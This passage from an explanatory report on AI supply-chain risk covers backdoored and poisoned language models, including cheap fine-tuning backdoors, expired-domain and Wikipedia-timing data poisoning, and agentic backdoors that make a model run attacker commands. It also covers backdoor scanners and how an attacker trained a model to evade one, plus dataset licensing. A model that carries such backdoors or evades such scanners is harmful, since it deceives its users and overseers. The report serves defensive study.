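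PoisonGPT is only loosely a backdoor, since it had no secret trigger and anyone who asked about the moon landing would get the false answer. In the notation above, $\tau(x)$ is any question on that subject. It did show the whole route from an edited file to a public download page. Mithril Security was developing a product to prove where models come from, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the danger.

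In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, who lectures at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security company Semgrep, showed how cheap malicious fine-tuning had become. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026) dates the first press report, in The Register, to 16 July. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, she first ran a harmless test of whether fine-tuning could make a model change its JavaScript coding conventions even when the user had told it not to, and found that it could. She then trained a model to write code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on the machine that used it. This needed only ten poisoned examples, took about an hour's work and cost under $100.

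*Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, a French report on the work, describes the hidden behaviours as active only under specific conditions, which makes this a backdoor in the full sense. Digital Trends reports that the model produced the flawed code "reliably" but gives neither a success rate nor a comparison of the model's ordinary performance before and after. The demonstration is good evidence about cost but much weaker evidence about stealth. The $100 also covers only making the model, and the attacker would still have to get somebody to use it.

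Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones. Anthropic found no effect of size between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, but it planted poisoned documents in the original training data instead of fine-tuning a finished model. The results may differ because the attacks were different. Neither is evidence that size protects a model.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how one researcher put backdoors into several open-weight coding models. Adding the backdoor to each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours of training on one GPU. The models inserted malicious code in 100% of their outputs on the one kind of task that served as the trigger, and behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried.

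All of these models were demonstrations. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) acknowledges that there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. This is only mildly reassuring, because people lack good ways to detect such poisoning.

### What a hash or signature can settle

A hash is a short number that a program computes from a whole file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash, and changing a single weight out of seven billion changes about half of those bits. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. If the company knows the hash of the laboratory's B and its own download has the same hash, the two files are identical.

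The comparison is only as reliable as the source of the published hash. If the company that downloaded a lookalike of B checked it against the hash on the lookalike's own page, the two would match. An attacker who takes over the laboratory's hub account can replace the hash along with the weights. A digital signature helps because the publisher makes it with a secret key that it can store outside the hub, so an attacker who has only the account password can't produce a valid signature for the altered file. The company must still know which key belongs to the laboratory.

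Compressed copies are harder to check because even a legitimate conversion changes the weights and therefore the hash, so a mismatch with the original isn't evidence of tampering. The company would have to either repeat the conversion from the genuine file with the same software and settings and compare the results, or trust the volunteer who made the copy.

Semgrep argues that even open weights are a "black box", since nobody can reverse-engineer a model the way they can a program. *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, on the security blog flyingpenguin, replies that a malicious fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so users who accept only the exact original release are unaffected, and that signing solved this kind of problem for software years ago. It adds that people who use a closed model through a company's servers are worse off, because the company can change the weights without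 notice and they have no file to check.

flyingpenguin is right about replacement and lookalikes, the two ways in which the company is most likely to receive an altered B. But the reply assumes that the original release is sound. If an employee of the laboratory, or an intruder on its training machines, put in the backdoor before the laboratory computed the hash, every check will succeed. The same applies if the backdoor came from poisoned public data. A matching hash or a valid signature proves that the file is the one the laboratory published, and to find out whether that file contains a backdoor, somebody has to examine the model itself.

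### The undetectability theorem

Such an examination has a mathematical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. The proof covers two settings with different assumptions.

In the first setting, the tester can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, and the result holds for any model. The trainer adds a hidden check that accepts an input only if it contains a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can make. To find even one input on which the clean and backdoored models differ, the tester would have to forge a signature. The proof therefore assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, as nearly all internet security does. It does not rule out that someone with access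 to the weights might spot the check.

In the second setting the tester has the weights, and the result covers far fewer models. According to Khilar's summary, it applies to two types of two-layer network, random Fourier features and random ReLU networks. The first layer of these networks normally consists of random numbers instead of learned ones, but the trainer chooses numbers that look random and contain a hidden pattern. Distinguishing these from truly random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. For the Fourier networks the problem is continuous learning with errors (recovering a hidden direction from noisy measurements), and for the ReLU networks it is a version of sparse principal component analysis (finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables).

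B is very different from a two-layer network with a random first layer, but later work has extended the theory to other networks. Khilar cites a result by Choudhary and colleagues for pretrained image models and one by Bogdanov and colleagues for a class of deep networks. In the second, the tampering would defeat even an inspector with unlimited computing power. None of the results Khilar lists covers a large language model.

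They also all assume that the attacker constructs the weights mathematically. Paxton-Fear and AISLE's researcher instead trained their models on bad examples, which is much simpler. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that training can only install a trigger check that training can learn, and that an inspector with the weights could then reconstruct it too. If this is right, the theorem rules out a scanner that works against every possible attacker, but not one that catches attacks made through training.

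### Scanning open-weight models

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for language models on 4 February. The company's researchers had noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples an attacker trained them on. The scanner therefore gets the model to reproduce memorised text, picks out suspicious strings and tests how the model responds to each one. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), a trigger causes the model to focus on it alone, in a recognisable pattern, and makes the output much less random. Partial or approximate versions of the trigger often activate the backdoor too. The user gets a ranked list of possible triggers and needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor.

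Khilar reports that the best published result for a scanner that runs the model is 36 of 41 backdoored models detected (88%), with no false positives. The scanner appears to be Microsoft's. Microsoft warns that its scanner works best on backdoors that always produce the same output.

Other backdoors may leak much less. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a model whose trigger was a certain attitude to a topic, with no fixed wording. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor. This tested only one part of Microsoft's method on one model, but it suggests that the 88% figure would not hold for triggers based on meaning.

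Khilar's own method doesn't run the suspect model at all. It subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of the suspect, $\Delta W = W - W_{\text{ref}}$, and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are almost useless, because any two fine-tunes of one base model have similar ones. The correlation between two clean fine-tunes was 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tuned several clean models for comparison and calculated, for each token $t$,

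$$z_t = \frac{s_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

where $s_t$ is the suspect's score, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation among the clean models. The token with the highest $z_t$ is the candidate. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, on two small language models, it was part of the actual trigger. The method also raised no false alarm on six clean models, once Khilar had adjusted for the overall size of each model's changes. Without the adjustment it flagged two of the six.

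These samples are small. With zero false alarms in six, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39%, and with 14 detections in 14, the true detection rate could be as low as 81% (both are 95% bounds). The models were also far smaller than those most companies use, and Khilar makes no claim for models much above a billion parameters. Another weights-only approach that Khilar cites fell from perfect discrimination at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

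Khilar's attempts to defeat the method are probably the most useful part of the work. The method still found the trigger in 12 of 14 models when the attacker did not change the layers that it reads. But an attacker who knew the formula could add a third term to the training objective to keep $z_t$-like scores small. The method then found nothing in any of the models, and the backdoor worked as well as before, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Attackers can train against a published scanner, so a detection rate measured before publication may not last.

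If the company has no access to the weights, it can only test the model by prompting it and examining its outputs. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested six models by repeatedly feeding each model's output back to it as the next input. This revealed a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the testers repeated the same prompt. On clean models, the feedback method raised 2 false alarms in 1,185 rounds (0.17%), while the repeated prompt raised none in 1,200. If rounds were independent, the feedback method would have a 29% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 200 rounds on a clean model. More rounds don't raise the chance of detection as dependably, since neither method found a trigger in one of the six models.

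Another approach is to monitor a model in use and try to detect when a backdoor acts. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROC scores of 0.987 to 0.992 on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen triggered response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Two rival detectors did little better than chance on a more complex trigger. flyingpenguin cites a similar figure, above 99%, for detectors that Anthropic tested on models it had backdoored itself. Such a detector might save the company from harm, but it can't help the company decide beforehand whether to download B. An AUROC also doesn't give the false-alarm rate, which depends on the alert threshold the user sets.

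Scanners often return a result between "clean" and "backdoored". *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner developed on three backdoored and five clean models. The scanner rated clean models "suspicious" when it found an anomaly but no associated harmful action, and at one stage a harmless tutorial on text encoding set off a false alarm. According to the paper, its tests do not establish how many unknown backdoors the scanner would find or how often it would flag clean models. One hub hosts more than a million models, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag 10,000 of them.

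### Facts and suspicions about one tampered model

If an investigator found the lookalike of B, a record could state as fact the file's hash, the account that offered it and the dates it was available. If the investigator also had the laboratory's original, subtracting one file from the other would show exactly which weights differ. The laboratory could confirm that it never published the lookalike.

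A record can also present the behaviour as fact if it gives enough detail for others to repeat the test. It might report that the lookalike gave the attacker's output on 98 of 100 triggered inputs and the genuine B on none, and list the software version and settings used. The result for the genuine B rules out the same fault in the laboratory's own model. Such evidence would probably meet the CVE Program's standard of "reasonable evidence". A scanner's alert alone probably would not, though a record could accurately state which scanner raised it and with what score.

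Malicious intent would usually remain unproven. The two files would also differ if somebody had fine-tuned B for an honest purpose, and Microsoft points out that benign failures can produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor. Semgrep notes that what one user considers poisoning, another may consider alignment, meaning the training that developers use to make a model refuse certain requests. The lookalike name would be evidence of bad faith, but it wouldn't identify the attacker.

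The investigator also could not be sure of having found everything, because a model can have a second backdoor with a different trigger, which the scanner could miss. The record could not safely list particular weights as the backdoor either. When Khilar restored every weight that the method had read to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. This matters little for the lookalike, since the company can replace the whole file. If the laboratory's first release already contained the backdoor, there would be no clean copy for comparison, and the record would have to rely on the model's behaviour alone.

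## Poisoning data before it is collected

Even a copy of model B with the correct hash may contain a backdoor learned from dataset D, whose text comes from web pages that other people control.

### How a stranger's text gets into a dataset

Large image datasets are usually lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, for example, has five billion addresses, each with a caption, and the images take up several hundred terabytes. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) give storage costs, privacy and copyright as the reasons for this arrangement.

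Text datasets more often start from a snapshot, a copy of many pages that an organisation makes at intervals and gives away. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its own articles. Common Crawl, a public archive holding petabytes of web pages, covers far more of the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, an open training corpus, and all of those in FineWeb, another corpus.

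The developer then runs software that extracts the plain text from each page and drops menus and other clutter. Filters discard pages that are too short, too repetitive, in the wrong language or rated as badly written by an automatic classifier. These filters are designed to remove poor text, not to find attackers. They also assess each document as a whole, so a planted paragraph can get through as part of a decent article.

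### Buying an address that is already on the list

The files at the addresses in a published list can change even though the list itself doesn't. Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and put a different image at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this "split-view" poisoning because the maintainer saw one image and later users receive another. The attacker can't alter the captions, which are part of the list.

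The team checked ten popular datasets and found that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each for less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, that is about 41,000 images. New datasets have the same problem. On the day COYO-700M came out in August 2022, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting addresses and some of the domains had already lapsed.

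The attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains. To find out how many do, the researchers bought a few expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering each with a "not found" error. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

To test what such a purchase could achieve, they also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The model put a chosen picture in the wrong category in 60% of attempts. Attempts to make an image filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time.

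### Editing a page just before the snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a bad edit made at a random time will rarely end up in a snapshot. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can instead time the edit to land just before the article is copied. The English Wikipedia made its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, and the software went through the articles in a fixed order over nearly a day. From the time the software had reached an article in the previous snapshot, the researchers could usually predict within about half an hour when it would reach that article again. They call this attack "frontrunning". The bad text stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer reverts the edit shortly afterwards.

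About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. Combining this with the error in their predictions, the researchers estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles in a snapshot. Across 36 language editions, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers made no edits, and they acknowledge that Wikipedia would probably block an attacker who edited on that scale, so the 6.5% is best read as the chance that one well-timed edit gets through.

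By the 2024 version of the paper, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets (four from LAION and two called Conceptual Captions) had responded by publishing SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers added an option to check these hashes to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version still had no hashes. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the timing problem and received the proposed defences, but the paper mentions no change to the snapshots.

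### Leaving a comment

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so Graf and colleagues looked for a way into the rest. They considered an attacker who uses software to post comments on many unrelated websites, and estimated the chance that text from one such attempt would reach a training corpus. The estimate multiplies three probabilities, namely that the page has comments, that text extraction keeps them, and that the page passes the filters:

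$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

So about 0.13% of attempts would succeed. The first factor, 3.4%, comes from a scan of 181,857 pages in Common Crawl. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

Graf and colleagues also say that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than all of Wikipedia. This is a little misleading, since an attacker would have to attempt a comment on every page in the archive to reach that share. The team inserted its comments into stored copies of pages, not live websites, and many real sites have protections against automated posting that stored pages don't show. An attacker couldn't use advertisements because their content doesn't appear in the extracted text.

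### A share of the data or a number of documents?

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks mainly by the share of the training data that the attacker controls, often 0.1%. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, that share is about 155,000 poisoned documents averaging 1,680 tokens each. If an attack's success depends on this share, larger models should be safer because they train on more clean data, which dilutes the poison.

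Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the same numbers of poisoned documents on models of different sizes. (Anthropic's finding on model size, in the section on weight tampering, comes from this study.) They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio earlier research had found to be efficient. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

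Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger and then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote normally until the trigger appeared and nonsense after it. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as success. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

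The 250 documents contained $250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000$ tokens. As a share of the training data for the largest and smallest models, at 20 tokens per weight, this is

$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%, \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{12{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.0035\%$$

The shares differ by a factor of about 22, yet the attack worked equally well. If the attacker had needed 0.0035% in both cases, poisoning the 13-billion-weight model would have taken about 5,400 documents.

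Smaller experiments had the same result for other behaviours. In one, a trigger made an open model switch from English to German. In another, the team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples still determined the attack's success when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. They also placed the poison in the training data themselves, so it did not have to get past anyone's filters. Anthropic likewise limits the result to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. The number of poisoned documents needed was "near-constant" between 6 billion and 260 billion training tokens, but Carlini and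 colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 500 billion weights would need 11 trillion tokens, about 42 times the largest training set Souly and colleagues used. The finding may or may not hold at that size.

*SilentCall* (2026) also supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but with a different threshold. It covers 161 attempts to fine-tune a model with 4 billion weights so that it would secretly misuse its software tools. No attempt succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The results suggest that 250 is not a universal threshold, but the amount of clean data varied only by a factor of four, so this is a weaker test of dilution than Souly's.

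*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. The researchers had a model that always answered in German generate 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the same model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when a comparable question didn't. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate was at most 4%.

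Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on simple regression. Suppose the model learns how far to link German with the task (continuing a list) and with the trigger (the name):

$$\text{German} \approx a \cdot \text{task} + b \cdot \text{trigger}$$

In the poisoned examples the task and the name always appear together, so any weights $a$ for the task and $b$ for the name fit if $a + b = 1$, and training tends to put the weight on the task. The clean examples contain the task without the name or the hidden German influence. They push $a$ towards 0, so $b$ must be close to 1, and the name becomes a trigger that works on any question. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data the team added.

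This result depends on what else is in the dataset, so neither a share nor a count predicts it alone. The experiments concern fine-tuning, and nobody knows yet how often the effect occurs when a developer trains a model from scratch on varied web text.

The share remains a sensible measure for a different kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how much worse a model becomes at predicting ordinary text when part of its training data is corrupt. If $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share and $\Delta$ the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, their measurements roughly follow

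$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Simple smooth models predict $a = 2$, meaning that doubling the share of poison would quadruple the damage. The measured exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time, which the paper tries to explain. The paper did not measure backdoors and used larger shares of poison than the backdoor studies, so it doesn't contradict Souly's work. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to compete with all the honest data, while one who wants to teach it a response to a rare trigger has almost no competition, because the honest data hardly ever contains that trigger.

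### False medical claims

Poisoned data can do harm without a trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and Alyakin, 2025) describes a simulated attack on The Pile, a popular open training dataset. The researchers counted how often medical terms appeared in the dataset, then planted false information about some of them and left others alone as controls. According to the paper's supplement, terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most common, and the names of particular drugs were among the rarest.

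A later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports that when 0.001% of the training data was misinformation, harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%. The models' scores on standard language tests did not change. The rise is modest, but a patient could receive one of the extra harmful answers without using a secret phrase.

As a safeguard, Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The review reports that this check caught 91.9% of harmful answers. Its F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms, was 85.7%. The method needs no access to the training data, but it works only in fields where experts have already recorded the correct relationships, and it leaves the model itself poisoned.

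### Whether the poison survives later training

After the first stage of training, developers almost always train a model further on clean conversations and tasks before releasing it, which might remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that continued clean training slowly weakened their German-switching attack. Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about the effect of size.

Graf and colleagues used comment-style text to make models favour one company over its competitor, for example Citroën over Renault. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, their largest model (1.3 billion weights) preferred the promoted company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After training on clean conversations, the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to 2.6. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

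In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an agent, a model that can operate a computer, run a command of the attacker's choice. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then put the models through three stages of clean training. When the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's request, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test prompts, and the smallest did so for 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string, the largest model did so for only 10.5%.

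The difference probably depends on what the clean training contradicts. Conversations about many subjects may dilute a general preference for Citroën, but they are unlikely to include the trigger and show the agent responding harmlessly. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest that clean training teaches an agent how to use its tools without correcting a false belief about when to use them.

All the models in this experiment had the same amount of training data, so it can't show whether a backdoor's success depends on the poisoned share of the data or the number of poisoned documents. The team also tried smaller doses with the rare trigger. With 2,500 poisoned documents (0.0005% of the data), the backdoor still worked on 1.4% of prompts, but this was a single run, and a dose twenty times larger did slightly worse. These results are too weak to conclude that 2,500 documents are enough for a useful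 attack on an agent.

None of these 2026 experiments trained a model larger than Souly's from scratch, and in all of them the researchers poisoned the data themselves. Confirmed cases outside the laboratory are even harder to find. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for addresses whose owner and image had both changed. In the smaller dataset they found one such domain, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, although they could examine only a sample of the domains with altered images. There are no confirmed cases in the later studies either.

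### Why such an attack is hard to record

A report that a dataset has been poisoned is ambiguous if the dataset is a list of web addresses, because the files at those addresses can change. Conceptual Captions 3M listed 3.3 million images in 2018. Five years later, Carlini and colleagues could still download 2.9 million of them, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed by August 2022, less than a year after the researchers' earliest copy. Two laboratories can therefore train on very different files under the same dataset name. An attacker could also serve poisoned images for a week and then restore the old ones, leaving the maintainer with nothing to inspect.

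It may be impossible to identify the harmful items. Clarke's poisoned lists are just numbers, and "malicious" describes the mixture better than any item in it. In Hu's most effective design, the documents were everyday technical notes that stated the false rule as a fact, without special formatting that a filter could look for. A record could quote a few examples, but readers could not use them to recognise the rest.

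There may also be no supplier to contact. Carlini and colleagues assume that everyone who maintains, copies or downloads the data behaves honestly. The previous owner of a domain only stopped paying for it, and a blog that accepts comments works as its owner intended. The research group can delete an address from D, but it can't correct the page at that address or identify who else copied it.

Listing affected and fixed versions is also difficult, because cleaning D doesn't repair existing models and may not protect new ones. If the group removes the bad items on 1 March, a model that the laboratory trains in April may still acquire the backdoor from a copy of D downloaded in January. The list would therefore have to go by download date, which model developers don't necessarily publish or even keep.

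### What the remedies cost

The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups defences by stage. Developers can remove suspicious examples before training, limit their influence during training, or look for poisoned models after training and repair them with a small set of clean data.

Filtering before training stops the problem early, but it has to be extremely thorough. If 10,000 poisoned documents reach the filter and 250 are enough for a backdoor, the filter must remove more than 97.5% of them. Stricter filters also throw away more good text. Carlini and colleagues cite a warning that careless filtering can erase the experiences of marginalised people. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or treating them separately, which would close one route for poisoning but also lose a lot of genuine discussion.

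Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of false claims. The behaviour that Souly and colleagues tested may therefore be among the easiest to filter out. Another common precaution is to train a small model on a suspicious batch and see what happens. Clarke's results suggest this can fail, because the batch may seem harmless until someone mixes it with the rest of the data.

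Content hashes are easy to publish and give complete protection against split-view poisoning, as long as people check them. Two older face datasets already had hashes in 2022, but most of the popular download scripts ignored them. The bigger drawback is lost data. A developer who insisted on matching hashes for Conceptual Captions 3M would keep 1.1 million images and discard 1.8 million that are still online, most of them presumably because a website had resized or compressed them. A comparison that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to pass it. Hashes also don't help if the bad content was already there when the maintainer made the list.

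A frozen snapshot gives everybody the same files, and would also let a record identify a specific version. For images, somebody has to pay for the storage and accept the legal risk of distributing other people's pictures. Freezing doesn't remove poison, though, and any bad edit in the snapshot stays there. Carlini and colleagues recommend holding a Wikipedia snapshot back for a day and applying corrections from trusted editors before release. In their data, volunteers had reverted 50% of bad edits after five minutes and 90% after a day, so the delay would cut the remaining vandalism by a factor of five. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them from a single badly timed edit. Both measures depend on volunteers noticing bad text, and Common Crawl has no equivalent of Wikipedia's editors.

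The dependable remedy for a model that has learned from poisoned data is to remove the bad items and retrain it from the beginning. Graf and colleagues needed about nine hours on four servers, each with several high-end GPUs, to train their model of 1.3 billion weights. The computation grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, and developers usually increase both together. A model ten times larger would therefore take about 100 times as long, or more than five weeks on the same servers. Retraining also requires finding all the bad items first. Additional training on clean data takes much less computation, but the backdoor in Hu's largest model was as strong after three stages of clean training as after one.

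Hu and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on their data being clean and should also check an agent's commands before it runs them. This would limit the damage from a backdoored agent, but it would slow the work and require more requests for human approval. Checking commands would do little for the company in the invented case if C gave customers false information, because there would be no command to block. The laboratory would have to retrain B on a cleaned copy of D, and the company would then have to fine-tune C again.

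## Licence obligations inside training datasets

Deleting every poisoned page from dataset D would not change its licence terms. To find out whether a non-commercial clause in those terms affects model C, the company needs to know who holds rights in the text, what conditions they attach to its use, and whether the law lets them enforce those conditions.

### Where the terms come from

Terms can attach to a dataset at several points in its history. Writers and photographers normally hold copyright in their work from the moment they make it, without registering it. The website that published the work may have terms of service, a contract that can restrict copying by software. Whoever compiles the dataset may acquire rights in the selection or in labels they add. If a language model wrote part of the data, the company that runs the model may limit how people use the output.

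*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset from 2016. Its makers took paragraphs from 539 Wikipedia articles and paid online workers to write more than 100,000 questions about them. The makers may well own the questions, but the paragraphs belong to Wikipedia's volunteer writers, who release them under a share-alike licence. Any licence the makers put on SQuAD can grant rights only in what they own, so a user may have to comply with Wikipedia's terms as well.

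The same team found that developers had used OpenAI's models to annotate about 12% of the datasets it examined. OpenAI's terms barred customers from using the output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI". Those terms are a contract with OpenAI's customers, so someone who only downloads a dataset that a customer published never agreed to them. It is unsettled whether OpenAI could enforce them against that person.

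### What the conditions require

Attribution is the most common licence condition. Mahari and colleagues put the share of dataset licences that require it at 73% in one place and 85% in another. Crediting one source is easy, but a developer who trains on several hundred datasets has to credit each one. Many developers cite only the collection, or nothing.

Even permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, require anyone who passes the material on to include the licence text and keep the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96.5% of 1,015 datasets with permissive labels lacked the full licence text in their files. Of the models trained on datasets that did have complete notices, only 27.59% kept them. A missing notice on a model isn't necessarily a breach, though, because it is unclear whether publishing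 a model counts as passing on its training data.

Whether a user breaks a non-commercial condition depends on the user's purpose. A university could study a dataset without breaking the condition, while a company that used the same file commercially would break it. Such conditions are easily lost when a dataset is used to train a model. The licence of the image dataset wukong100m forbids commercial use and modified versions, but *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 89 models trained on it and none that carried the restriction forward.

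Share-alike means that anyone who adapts the material must release the result under the same terms. If B counts as an adaptation of D, the laboratory may have had no right to publish B under a more permissive licence. The company is in a better position if it keeps C on its own servers, since the Creative Commons version of the condition applies only when somebody shares the adapted material. A developer who merges two datasets with different share-alike licences may be unable to satisfy both, because each licence requires its own terms for the whole.

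Use restrictions forbid particular activities, such as surveillance or medical decision-making. Developers introduced them more recently, mainly for AI, and they are more common on models than on datasets. Almost any business could use a dataset whose licence forbids medical decision-making, but a hospital might not be able to.

Researchers disagree about datasets with no licence. Mahari and colleagues argue that the creators have imposed no conditions, so developers can often treat these datasets as open to commercial use, depending on the country and how much risk they accept. Jewitt and colleagues argue in *Don't Trust the Label* that without a licence the creator keeps every right. Copyright law generally favours Jewitt's reading, since authors don't have to state any conditions to be protected, but Mahari's may fairly describe how many developers behave.

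### An MIT label above stricter terms

UltraFeedback is a text dataset that developers use to train chatbots. Its Hugging Face page lists an MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. In *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (2025), Kim, Sohn and colleagues at LG AI Research traced what went into the dataset.

LG found that UltraFeedback's sources included several other datasets and output from GPT-4, which OpenAI prohibits using to develop competing models. Some of those datasets also contained output from OpenAI's models, and some drew on Common Crawl. LG graded UltraFeedback A-3, meaning low risk and commercially usable, when it considered only the dataset's own licence. When it included the sources, the grade fell to C-2, the lowest, which LG considers unsuitable even for internal research.

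The MIT label may be honest. UltraFeedback's publisher can grant generous terms for its own contribution, but it can't waive conditions set by OpenAI or by the people who wrote millions of web pages. A developer who reads only the label learns the terms for the publisher's contribution but not for the material it was built from.

### Checking labels by hand

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of lawyers and machine-learning researchers, audited 44 popular collections containing 1,858 text datasets for fine-tuning. Annotators collected every licence listed for each dataset on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code (an index of research datasets and software) and in the original papers. They then looked for a licence that the creators had applied to the data rather than to the accompanying code. If a dataset had several licences, they used the strictest.

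Licence information was missing for 72% of the datasets on GitHub, 70% on Papers with Code and 69% on Hugging Face. The annotators reduced this to about 30%, so many creators had chosen a licence that the hosting sites didn't show. Contributors often seem to have listed the licence of a project's code as the licence of the data.

Mahari and colleagues report that 27% of Hugging Face's licence labels, covering 505 datasets, were too permissive. For 217 of these datasets, Hugging Face listed no licence but the creators had restricted use. A cautious company would have avoided those anyway, so the 462 datasets that Hugging Face presented as open to commercial use are more relevant to it. The audit's annotators agreed that 176 of them (38%) were open to commercial use and could find no licence from the creators for 164 (35%). The creators of the other 122 (26%) had limited them to non-commercial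 or academic use. Some of the 122 may be in that group only because the audit counted OpenAI's terms as a non-commercial licence, which the paper acknowledges is a simplification.

The method relies on the dataset creators' own statement of the licence. If they had no right to grant a permissive licence because the source text came with stricter terms, the audit would still classify the dataset as commercially usable. The annotators did record where the text came from, so a lawyer could start by checking those sources. The audit covered curated fine-tuning datasets, not web-scale collections like D, and the labels on hosting sites may have changed since 2023.

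### Tracing sources with an AI agent

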